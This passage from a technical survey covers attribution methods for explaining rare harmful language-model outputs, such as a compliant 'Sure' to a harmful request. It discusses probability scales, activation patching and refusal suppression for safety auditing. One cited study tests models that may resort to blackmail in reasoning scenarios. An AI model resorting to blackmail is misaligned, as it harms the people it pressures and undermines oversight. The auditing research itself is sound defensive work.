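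Hao attributed logits, so softmax did not contribute to the vanishing signal. The likely cause is that the counter returns almost exactly to zero after equal numbers of a's and b's, which leaves the method almost nothing to pass back to those letters.

Integrated gradients worked better, though only on some networks. On a network that searched for certain pairs of letters, the method still gave non-zero scores at saturation levels well beyond the point where multiplying the gradient by the input gave only zeros. But its heatmaps differed visibly between three almost identical versions of that network. On another network, which matched brackets, it gave only zeros, presumably because the output changed so abruptly that the change fell between the sampled points. Today's large language models don't use LSTM gates, so Hao's percentages are little guide to how often their explanations would be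 blank.

The other test showed that a path can accumulate noise as well as signal. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) applied integrated gradients to the logits of three image classifiers, using 2,500 images. It split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. For Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along the path on average.

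The remaining 72% of the path accounted for only a tenth of the rise, yet its attributions were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the first part. They included large positive and negative values that mostly cancelled out, and they were worse at identifying which pixels mattered. Miglani and colleagues therefore proposed Split IG, which stops at the 90% point, and found that it identified important pixels better than the full path did.

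### Later changes to the path

Later methods are designed to rely less on flat or noisy parts of the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by how fast the output is changing there, and takes more samples where it changes fastest. In one example, 50 samples placed this way gave results comparable to 600 evenly spaced ones. On standard image tests, the method beat both ordinary integrated gradients and the version that stops at 90%.

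Other variants change the path or the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that changes the inputs with small gradients first, to avoid noise, and another that follows steep gradients, to avoid saturation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over several baselines sampled along the path.

### A small probability still gives a small total

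None of these changes solves the problem for a rare output if the attributed quantity is still its probability. Integrated gradients satisfies *completeness*, meaning that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output's probability for the real prompt minus its probability for the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that this holds for any smooth path between the two endpoints, although the path affects how the total is divided among the inputs. If "Sure" has a probability of one in a million for the real prompt and one in a billion for the baseline, the attributions must add up to 0.000000999. An individual attribution can exceed that total only if negative ones offset it.

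Walker and colleagues' weighting makes the total even smaller, because the attributions then add up to the integral of (dF/dα)² along the path. If the probability rises steadily from nearly zero to one in a million, that integral is about one in a trillion.

The usual advice about baselines doesn't help much either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly all of the output. For a behaviour this rare, almost any ordinary prompt would meet that condition.

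Attributing probability also gives too much weight to the end of the path. Suppose the log-probability of "Sure" rises at a constant rate between the baseline and the real prompt. Half of the increase in probability then comes in the last tenth of the path, so an input that has most of its effect earlier gets little credit. Unlike the smaller size of a single gradient, this can change how the method ranks the inputs. If log-probability is attributed instead, the total is 6.9 for the same endpoints, and each tenth of the path contributes equally.

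## On which scale should an unlikely output be explained?

An attribution tool divides a change in one number among its possible causes, so someone has to choose the number. The five common choices for a single token are its probability, its log-probability, its log-odds, its raw logit, and the gap between its logit and another token's (the *logit difference*). Probability barely changes near zero, which is a drawback for explaining unlikely outputs, but the other four can also give different attributions.

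Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.99, "I" with probability 0.009 and "Sure" with probability one in a million, while all other tokens share the rest. The table shows how four changes affect each measure of "Sure".

| Change inside the model | Raw logit | Logit difference from "Sorry" | Log-probability | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
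| Logit of "Sure" rises by 2.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +0.000009 |
| Logit of "Sorry" falls by 2.3 | 0 | +2.3 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +0.000008 |
| Every logit rises by 2.3 | +2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of "I" rises by 7 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −0.0000009 |

Raising every logit equally doesn't change what the model writes, but it raises the raw logit of "Sure" as much as a tenfold increase in the model's likelihood of complying would. Weakening "Sorry" makes "Sure" nine times more likely, but the raw logit of "Sure" doesn't reflect this. The logit difference is accurate in both cases, but it doesn't reflect the rise of "I" because it compares "Sure" only with "Sorry". Log-probability and log-odds agree in every row, as they always do for a rare token.

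### The trouble with raw logits

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn the table's third row into a general argument. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit. Softmax cancels it:

exp(f_i(x) + g(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) + g(x)) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one on every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g. Since g can be anything, someone could choose it to make the gradient highlight any word in the prompt. Two networks that behave identically could therefore get different explanations. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

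In ordinary image classifiers, though, maps of logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients reflect an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained classifiers to make this implicit model match real images more closely, the maps improved. This may explain why raw logits often work, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because an auditor wants to know why the model produced an output, not what a typical input for that output looks like.

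*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the raw logit somewhat unprincipled but says it tends to work in practice. Because the logit is taken before the softmax, it doesn't flatten near 0 or 1 as a probability does. It also separates direct support for a token from changes in other tokens' logits. Subtracting the average logit removes any shift common to all tokens, and TransformerLens, a popular library for studying language models, does this by default.

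Centring the logit of "Sure" doesn't capture the weakening of "Sorry". In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, lowering one logit by 2.3 lowers the average by about 0.00005, so the centred logit hardly changes. Subtracting the average over a few relevant options works better. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right answer's logit with the average over the four options of a multiple-choice question, so the measure also detects components that help by lowering the wrong answers' logits.

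### Why the dominant token wins

Let t be the rare token and d the dominant one. Dividing one softmax probability by the other gives p_t / p_d = exp(z_t − z_d), and taking logarithms gives

ln p_t = z_t − z_d + ln p_d

If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.99, the last term is only −0.01. The log-probability of a rare token is therefore almost exactly its logit minus the dominant token's. The same holds for gradients:

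∇ ln p_t = ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j ≈ ∇z_t − ∇z_d

Explaining the probability of "Sure" is therefore largely a matter of explaining why "Sorry" is more likely. The phrase that raises the probability of "Sure" most might only make the request look innocent, which makes a refusal less likely but doesn't favour "Sure" over other non-refusal openings.

An auditor can tell these cases apart by computing the two gradients separately, or by checking the probability of an irrelevant token such as "Banana". Weakening "Sorry" multiplies the probability of every other token by the same factor. If a phrase makes "Sure" and "Banana" both nine times more likely, it has weakened the refusal. If only "Sure" becomes more likely, the phrase specifically promotes compliance.

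The logit difference works best when the answer has one natural alternative. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". A part of the network that raises the logits of all names would raise the logit of "Mary" without helping to work out who received the book. Subtracting the logit of "John" removes that part's effect.

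Its main weakness is that damage to the model can look like a finding. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that breaking the network so that its output becomes more random lowers the leading answer, which raises the logit difference of the other one. They list log-probability as free of this problem, but it isn't when the token starts out less likely than chance. If a broken network gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability, "Sure" would rise to one in 50,000, 20 times its original probability. A careless auditor could mistake the damaged part for a safety mechanism. "Banana" is a useful check here too, because it would also have become much more likely.

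### Several acceptable tokens

Log-odds compare a token with all its rivals at once, so nobody has to choose one. They also extend easily to a set of tokens. *Steering to Say No* (2026) measures how strongly a model leans towards refusing with the score

ln Σ_{t in R} p_t − ln Σ_{t not in R} p_t

where R contains typical first tokens of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "I". This score can detect shifts too small to change whether the model refuses. The weak point is the choice of R, since "I" also begins "I can help with that".

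*ContextCite* (2024) uses log-odds for a different reason. It removes different combinations of passages from a prompt and fits a linear model to predict the effect on the probability of the original response. A linear model's predictions can fall outside the range of 0 to 1, so it predicts log-odds instead of probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) takes the same approach.

For rare outputs, log-probability is nearly equal to log-odds, and it has the advantage that the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to that of the whole response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, scores a prompt token by subtracting the response's log-probability without the token from its log-probability with it. When an output is nearly certain, log-probability levels off near zero, so log-odds are the better choice.

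The probability scale also has advantages. The probabilities of alternative tokens add up to the probability of getting any one of them, and a difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, which makes different prompts easier to compare. For these reasons, *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports probability differences alongside logit differences. In one of its tasks, the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one, and the measure is the total probability of all acceptable endings minus that of the unacceptable ones. This works well if the acceptable endings have a substantial share of the probability, but it would be nearly useless for a behaviour with a total probability of one in a million.

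### Swapping activations between two runs

Much of the evidence about these measures comes from *activation patching*, a way of finding which parts of a network produce a behaviour. An *activation* is the output of some part of the network on a particular input. The parts of interest are usually *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and *MLP layers*, which process each token's information separately. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with a pair of prompts about landmarks:

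1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one part's activation with the saved one.
3. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every part of interest.

Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching finds the parts that deal with the landmark and ignores those that, say, recognise English. Zhang and Nanda put the logit difference (LD) on a scale where 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it had the full effect of changing the prompt:

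effect = (LD_patched − LD_unpatched) / (LD_source − LD_unpatched)

Here the source is the run that supplied the saved activation.

Which heads an activation swap finds can depend on the direction of the swap. Suppose two heads can each trigger a refusal alone, and the auditor has one prompt that the model refuses and a similar one that it answers. Copying activations one at a time from the answered prompt into the refused one finds neither head, because the other still triggers the refusal. Copying them in the opposite direction finds both. If the refusal needs both heads together, copying from the answered prompt into the refused one finds both and copying in the opposite direction finds neither, so it is worth trying both directions.

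### How probability hides suppressors

Some parts of a network lower the probability of the answer it eventually gives. Earlier research on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, had found two attention heads that do this to the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching would find them again. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, then patched in each head's activation from the original sentence.

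In the altered sentence, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which meant a drop of at least 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they measured logit difference instead.

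Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which cut the average probability of the original answer to 0.0005. They could no longer detect either head using probability, but could still detect both using logit difference. For this reason, they recommend avoiding probability as a measure.

The problem is much worse for a rare harmful output, because the parts that suppress it are often the ones an auditor most wants to find. Patching in another suppressor can barely lower a probability that is already one in a million. Removing a suppressor can have a larger effect, but if several each cut the odds tenfold, removing one raises the probability only to one in 100,000.

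Measuring probability can also change where a behaviour seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.3 times the total at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that logits suit this kind of experiment because each part of the network adds its output to a running total, called the *residual stream*, and the network computes the logits from the final total. A part can therefore easily add 2 to a logit, but this could raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other parts have added.

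One recommendation is to compute several measures, trust logit difference most if they disagree, and check each answer separately to see which one's score changed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) follows this practice in a study of Qwen3-4B, with separate log-probabilities for the two competing answers on 160 pairs of prompts.

### An answer the model is told not to give

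In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used log-odds to study how a model suppresses a correct answer it could otherwise give. They told Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word and not to use a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the two instructions conflict if the forbidden word is "California" but not if it is "Florida".

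On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000. That average covers only prompts the team selected for strong suppression, where the odds fell by a factor of at least 100 and the model gave the right answer more than half the time when it was allowed.

The suppressed answer often starts near certainty, so log-probability would be a poor measure here. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 99.9% and three heads each cut its odds by a factor of ten. If they act one after another, the probability falls to 99.0%, then 90.9%, then 50%. Measured in probability, the last head seems to have about 45 times the effect of the first, and the effects are similarly uneven in log-probability. In log-odds, each head contributes the same amount, −2.3.

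The team split the final residual stream into 1,057 parts: the initial embedding (the numbers that represent the last token), 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They scored part i as the average of

log-odds(part i from the forbidden run, the rest from the permitted run) − log-odds(all parts from the permitted run)

They swapped only what each part adds directly to the final total, ignoring its influence on later parts. Swapping the 35 highest-ranked parts together suppressed the answer as strongly, on average, as swapping all 1,057. Larger versions of Llama-2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, needed 36 and 34 parts. The remaining parts may still have an effect, since some push towards the forbidden answer and cancel part of the suppression.

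One highly ranked head tended to attend to "California" even when that word was allowed, so the team predicted that mentioning California elsewhere could set off the suppression by accident. To test this, they forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and told the model that it was an assistant "from California". The probability of the right answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, a cut of about 120-fold in its odds. Undoing the change in the top suppressor head raised the probability to 37.3%, in the top three heads to 59.9%, and in those heads plus the top four MLP layers to 94.3%.

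This is good evidence that the log-odds ranking found parts that suppress answers, at least in this model, but it does much less to explain how they do so. The 28 heads among the top 35 parts behaved quite differently from one another, and the team couldn't fully work out what determines even one head's attention.

### Log-odds as evidence

Wang and colleagues also give log-odds a statistical interpretation. Suppose someone thinks an event has probability p and then receives some news. If the news has probability a when the event is going to happen and b when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives

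new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(a/b)

The ratio a/b is the *Bayes factor*. News that is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't adds 2.3 to the log-odds, however likely the event was beforehand. If several pieces of news are independent given whether the event happens, their contributions add up. On this interpretation, each part of the network supplies a piece of evidence about the next word, and the part's score is the average logarithm of that evidence's Bayes factor.

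This depends on the independence assumption, which the team checked by comparing the sum of the individual scores with the effect of swapping the same parts together. The sum was close to the joint effect for small numbers of parts, especially in the larger models, but was smaller than the joint effect for larger numbers. Redundant parts would make the sum too large, so the parts seem to reinforce each other. This may be because the network rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, which makes the effect of one part depend on the size of the total.

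The individual scores are therefore reasonable for choosing which parts to investigate, but their sum can understate a group's effect. An auditor who wants to know the effect of 35 parts has to swap all 35 at once. Softmax alone makes contributions to a logit add up in log-odds, so the interpretation doesn't require the network to do statistical reasoning.

### How much the choice matters in practice

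Changing the scale can substantially reorder the explanation of an output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. For 120 general-knowledge questions, Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens separately by their contribution to each answer token's logit, log-probability and probability. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

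| Scales compared | Rank correlation | Share of top five tokens in common |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Log-probability and probability gradients rank the tokens identically at any one input. The low correlation between them therefore probably comes from the path, where probability gradients give little weight to points where the answer is unlikely.

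Numerical error may also account for some of the disagreement. Small movements along the path can switch a token to different experts, which makes the output jump in ways the gradients don't capture. In a related test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the attributions differed from the change it should have equalled by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. The rankings were still informative. When Nguyen removed the top-ranked tokens first, the answer's score fell faster than with random rankings for 91% of answer tokens.

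Nguyen used greedy decoding, so every answer token was the model's top choice. The correlations could be quite different for rare outputs, so we can't treat 0.47 as a general figure. The experiment also didn't include log-odds, and although it shows that the scales give different results, it doesn't show which scale is right.

Image classifiers allow a more direct test, because researchers can plant the cause of an output. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, 2024) trained classifiers to give a chosen label whenever an image contained a particular pattern, then checked whether nine attribution methods could find it. Methods related to integrated gradients did better with logits, while methods based on coarse maps of the network's internal activity did better with probabilities. Simple gradient methods gave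 mixed results.

The choice of scale mattered less as the number of possible labels grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because softmax spreads probability more evenly over more labels, although a confident classifier still puts nearly all of it on one. The finding may not extend to unlikely outputs from a language model, even one with tens of thousands of tokens, because the explained labels were ones that the classifiers had learned to give almost every time.

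Log-odds helps most clearly when tracing outputs to training documents. Yu and colleagues found that the usual loss gives too little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. In one of their tests, a model had learned invented rules for sending objects to one of two queues. With the usual loss, the tracing tool gave its highest scores to the objects' names and ranked a document that taught the relevant rule 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, it gave its highest scores to the words that stated the outcome and ranked the same document 12th.

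Across six attribution methods, using log-odds and scoring each document by its highest-scoring tokens raised the share of relevant documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On the outside benchmark, removing the documents identified by EK-FAC, the strongest existing method there, cut the retrained model's accuracy by 30%. With both changes, the cut was 46%.

One of the methods, TRAK, already computed gradients of log-odds but then multiplied each document's score by roughly 1−p to match the usual loss. Its improvement came from leaving out that multiplication.

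For a rare output, these gains come from applying log-odds to the documents. If the output is a single token, switching it from log-probability to log-odds only rescales its gradient, which multiplies every document's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the documents that taught the model the output may contain tokens it now predicts with near certainty, and log-odds recover those documents. Yu and colleagues tested facts that their models had learned, so it remains to be seen how well this works when the output is rare.

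### Ranking causes and ranking risks

A sceptic might object that log-odds make trivial changes look as important as large ones. Raising the probability of a failure from one in a trillion to one in a billion adds about 6.9 to its log-odds, about as much as raising it from 3% to 97%. Over 100 million relevant queries, the first change raises the expected number of failures from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the second raises it from 3 million to 97 million.

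The change in log-odds is a bad way to rank risks. Suppose one phrase raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion, and another raises it from 0.001 to 0.002. The first phrase changes the log-odds about ten times as much, but the second adds about a million times as many failures per query. A developer deciding which problem to fix should consider the change in probability, the number of queries it applies to and the harm each failure does.

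Ranking causes is a different task, because causes tend to multiply the odds. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a trillion and three phrases each make it a thousand times more likely, any one phrase raises the probability to only one in a billion, but all three together raise it to one in a thousand. An auditor who dismissed each phrase because its own effect was negligible would miss the combination. Real prompts can have effects nearly this large. Angell and colleagues' paraphrase for Phi-4 made a harmful answer about 300 million times more likely.

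Wang and colleagues defend the sensitivity of log-odds with an example from betting. A gambler's best strategy is very different if an event has a probability of 1% rather than 0.00001%, but hardly changes between 50% and 51%. This is true of the odds a gambler should accept. But both gaps are about one percentage point, so they change the expected number of failures by about the same amount. The example therefore supports log-odds only for ranking causes.

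Explanations of extremely unlikely outputs call for caution. During training, the direct correction to a wrong token's logit is proportional to the probability the model gives that token. At one in a trillion there is almost no correction, so the exact logit may be largely a side effect of how the network learned other things. A phrase that multiplies such a probability by a thousand may have no consistent connection with the behaviour. Before treating the phrase as a cause, it is worth checking whether it has a similar effect in several paraphrases of the prompt.

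Probability becomes useful again once the auditor has a candidate cause and wants to know whether removing it fixes the problem. For a rare behaviour, that means measuring its rate before and after the repair. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar distinction. They want a measure that gives partial credit when exploring a network, but when confirming a finding, it can be enough to check whether the model gets the answer right.

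## How can a long or varied rare behaviour be explained?

Log-probability and log-odds help explain a single unlikely token, but a harmful answer can be hundreds of tokens long and worded in thousands of ways. If an auditor has the exact text of one answer, they can compute its probability without waiting for the model to generate it. Explaining every answer that a judge would flag is harder, because different wordings can have different causes.

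### Scoring a response the model did not write

To score a known response, the auditor appends it to the prompt, runs the whole text through the model once and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. This works equally well for a common response and one with a probability of one in a trillion, because it requires no sampling.

The individual terms also show where the response becomes unlikely. Suppose a harmful answer begins like this:

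| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.000001 | −13.82 |
| , | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| here | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| are | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| the | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| steps | 0.7 | −0.36 |

The total is about −15.7, and "Sure" accounts for 88% of it. Once the model has written "Sure", the rest is relatively likely, so the auditor should try to explain "Sure" and can largely ignore "steps".

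A token can have a low probability without being odd. If a story could name its hero in 10,000 equally likely ways, whichever name the model writes has a log-probability of −9.2. Comparing a token's log-probability with the average over all the tokens the model might have written there, weighted by their probabilities, helps show whether the token is odd. For the hero's name, the average is also −9.2. Where the model would write "Sorry" 99% of the time, the average is above −0.1, so a log-probability of −13.82 for "Sure" is very unusual.

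The score also describes the model's raw probabilities, which may differ from those of the deployed product. If the product samples only from the 40 most probable tokens and "Sure" isn't among them, it will never produce this answer.

### An audit that never waits for the output

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) used this kind of scoring to test whether a company trains its model on documents that users upload, which many companies promise not to do by default. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, then gives better ratings to answers that include an odd flourish, such as a fixed string of emojis. If the company trains on the documents and ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to add the flourish when it sees the marker.

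The auditor doesn't wait for the flourish to appear. For each of many new documents, they take the start of an ordinary answer, add the flourish and compute

ln P(flourish | document with marker, question, start of answer) − ln P(flourish | document without marker, question, start of answer)

The average difference was about 0.08 for models trained on question-answering documents and 0.12 for models trained on meeting summaries, which means the marker made the flourish only about 8% and 13% more likely, respectively. If the flourish normally appeared in one answer in 1,000, detecting an 8% increase at two standard errors by counting flourishes would take about 1.2 million sampled answers with the marker and as many without it.

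Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models on each dataset, breaking the promise for half of them. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of the compliant models, the audit caught 67% of the non-compliant ones on question answering (90% interval 33% to 77%) and 60% on meeting summaries. The auditor's conversations made up 1% of the training data, and the signal disappeared when they made up less than 0.1%.

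The audit needs access to log-probabilities, which not every company provides. It also measures the flourish's probability after one particular opening, so it shows that the marker has an effect but not how often users would see the flourish.

### Which tokens can take the credit?

Each token in a response depends on both the prompt and the response so far. An attribution tool can divide credit among all these tokens or only among those in the prompt. Nguyen illustrates the difference with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the tool divides credit for "noir" among all earlier tokens, most of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If it credits only the prompt, most goes to "black".

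In Nguyen's experiment with general-knowledge questions, 29% of the attribution went to tokens the model had already generated, 25% to the question and 10% to the system prompt. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, especially one that marks the start of the text and has no content. The model generated its own tokens in response to the question, so their larger share doesn't show that the question mattered less. Nguyen calls the mistake of thinking it does the *self-attribution fallacy*.

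The alternative is to keep the response so far in the text but give credit only to the prompt. This also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared 56% of their top five tokens on average, so computing the usual attribution and ignoring the response's share isn't enough.

For the harmful answer above, a tool that explains "steps" would probably give most of the credit to "Sure, here are the". This is correct but doesn't help the auditor, who wants to know what in the prompt led to "Sure". Restricting the credit for "steps" to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the tool still treats "Sure" as given. The auditor should instead attribute the log-probability of the whole response to the prompt. That total includes the term for "Sure", which changes more with the prompt than the terms for tokens the model was nearly certain to write.

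In a long response, however, hundreds of ordinary tokens can dilute the signal from the few that matter. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes this problem in an attempt to trace a learned behaviour back to the training rollouts that produced it. Gradients for whole responses didn't locate the behaviour, but the gradient for its trigger token aligned modestly with a target direction in all three training runs, with cosines from 0.114 to 0.295. An auditor can avoid some of this dilution by scoring each token separately and explaining only the unlikely ones.

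Another approach traces credit back through the response. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) records how much each token influences each later one, then passes the influence of generated tokens back to the prompt. Suppose "steps" gets 80% of its credit from "Sure" and 20% from the request, while "Sure" gets all of its credit from the prompt's claim that the user is a chemist. Passing the credit back gives the claim 80% and the request 20%. This is more informative than stopping at "Sure", but errors in the individual scores can build up over a long chain.

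### Replacing a word with everything it could have been

Many tools measure a word's importance by deleting it or putting a filler in its place, which can leave a prompt that no one would write. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids this by averaging over every token that could have stood there. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token in a given slot is

A = ln [ P(r | p) / Σ_v B(v) × P(r | p with v in the slot) ]

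where B(v) is the probability that the slot contains v, given the rest of the prompt. Language models only predict forwards, so the method uses Bayes' rule to take account of the words after the slot:

B(v) ∝ P(v | earlier words) × P(later words | earlier words, v)

The response stays the same throughout, so the method can explain an answer that the model would almost never write.

A positive score means the actual word makes the response more likely than a typical replacement would, and a negative score means it makes the response less likely. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct received a short text labelled "Passage", followed by a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. Its answer began with the right year, then rambled. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's top replacement would have turned the label into something like "Sentence". With "Sentence"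 as the label, the model gave a more coherent answer.

A word can be essential to the response and still have a score near zero if the rest of the prompt makes it predictable. The sum in the denominator includes the actual word, so the score can never exceed −ln B(actual word). Suppose a word makes a response 100 times more likely than any replacement would. If the rest of the prompt gives that word a 10% chance of filling the slot, its score is 2.2. If the rest of the prompt gives it a 99% chance, its score is only 0.01. In the experiments, most tokens with scores near zero had few plausible replacements under the model.

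Rare responses can also produce large negative scores. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million probability with the actual word and with nearly every replacement, but a 10% probability with one replacement that has a 0.1% chance of filling the slot. That replacement dominates the average, and the score is −4.6. The auditor learns little about the actual word from this score, but does learn that a small change to the prompt could make the failure common.

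The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, scoring every token in a 30-token prompt means evaluating 1.5 million altered prompts. The experiments covered seven prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. They tested the method on responses that the models gave readily, so its performance on rare responses is unknown.

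### Asking a tool to trace an unlikely token

Once the auditor knows that "Sure" is the token to explain, they may want to see how the network produces it. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how information flows from the prompt, through *features*, to a possible next token. Features are patterns of activity that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to the ends of plural nouns. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that draws these graphs.

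By default, the tool traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.99, the tool traces only "Sorry", and the auditor gets a detailed explanation of the refusal. Tracing more tokens may not help much, because thousands of tokens could be more likely than "Sure". But the tool also accepts any function of the logits as its target, so the auditor can trace the logit of "Sure" minus that of "Sorry".

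Even with the right target, the graph leaves out some causes. The tool treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information a head passed on but not why it attended to a particular word. For example, it wouldn't show why Wang and colleagues' suppressor head attended to "California". The features also capture the network's activity only imperfectly, and Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph can miss important mechanisms if much of the influence comes from activity the features don't capture.

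### From one string to every failure

Suppose the target behaviour is any response that a judge counts as a failure. Let H be the set of these responses, and let θ be something the auditor can adjust gradually, such as the strength of one attention head's output. The failure rate is the total probability of the responses in H:

P(θ) = Σ_{y in H} p_θ(y)

The slope of any probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

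dP/dθ = Σ_{y in H} p_θ(y) × d ln p_θ(y)/dθ

Dividing both sides by P gives

d ln P/dθ = Σ_{y in H} [p_θ(y)/P] × d ln p_θ(y)/dθ

The term in square brackets is the share of failures that consist of the exact response y. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average slope of log-probability over failures sampled from the model. Reichherzer and colleagues prove this identity and use it with an altered model to estimate failure rates. The identity holds only if the judge's standards stay the same as θ changes.

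The identity means that tools for explaining a single string can also explain a whole class. The auditor samples some failures, computes the gradient of each one's log-probability and averages the gradients. The precision of the average depends on how many failures are sampled and how much their gradients vary. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 1, then 25 failures give a standard error of 0.2, whether the failure rate is 1% or one in a million. But finding 25 failures takes about 25 million rollouts at the lower rate.

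An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a phrase makes half the failures more likely and the other half less likely by the same factor, its average slope is zero. Grouping the failures by type and averaging within each group would reveal both effects.

### When a rare form takes over

The identity describes very small changes, but rewriting a prompt can multiply a response's probability many times. Suppose the behaviour consists of two strings, and a change to the prompt makes one twice as likely and the other 100 times as likely.

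| | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common string | 0.000009 | 0.000018 | 2 |
| Rare string | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Either string | 0.00001 | 0.000118 | 11.8 |

The change makes the behaviour 11.8 times more likely, but its most common string only twice as likely. That string's share of failures falls from 90% to 15%. An auditor who had studied only that string would have underestimated the effect of the change by a factor of nearly six.

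For a large change, the auditor should average the factors themselves, weighted by each string's original share of the failures: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8. Averaging their logarithms with the same weights gives 1.08, or a factor of only 3. Using the shares after the change gives an average logarithm of 4.0, or a factor of 55. The true factor always lies between these two estimates, and a wide gap between them suggests that the mix of failures has changed.

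A small sample of failures can easily miss the string that matters. If the auditor has ten failures from before the change, there is a 35% chance that all ten are the common string and the change seems only to double the failure rate. Even a large sample may miss a form that makes up one failure in 10,000, yet a prompt that makes this form a million times more likely would raise the overall failure rate about a hundredfold. It is therefore worth sampling failures again after any large change.

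### Why a hand-written example can mislead

When failures are hard to find, explaining a hand-written one instead can mislead, because the failures users see may have other causes. An attribution tool will produce scores for the hand-written text, but they explain only why the model gives that text its probability. For example, a hand-written failure might open with "Sure", while the model's real failures begin with a warning and then give the instructions anyway. Removing the cause of "Sure" would then not prevent the real failures.

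*Thought Branches* (2025) provides some evidence that the source of a text matters. It tested the effect of changing sentences in a model's reasoning in scenarios where the model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts, had little effect on how often it did so. The model often ignored these sentences, which tended to fit badly with the surrounding text. Sentences that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. These experiments concern changes to reasoning, so they support the warning about hand-written failures only indirectly.

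Failures from a closely related model can be unrepresentative too. Reichherzer and colleagues altered models to make them fail more often at writing secure code, then checked whether the failures matched those of the original models. For three of the 12 models and tasks in their test on longer functions, at most 12% of the original model's failures had a form that also appeared in the altered model's sample, and for two of these three, none did.

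The judge's false flags can be just as misleading. When they outnumber the real failures, averaging over all the flagged responses mostly explains why the model writes text that the judge wrongly flags. The auditor should therefore check which flagged responses are real failures before explaining them.

### Learning from the judge's scores

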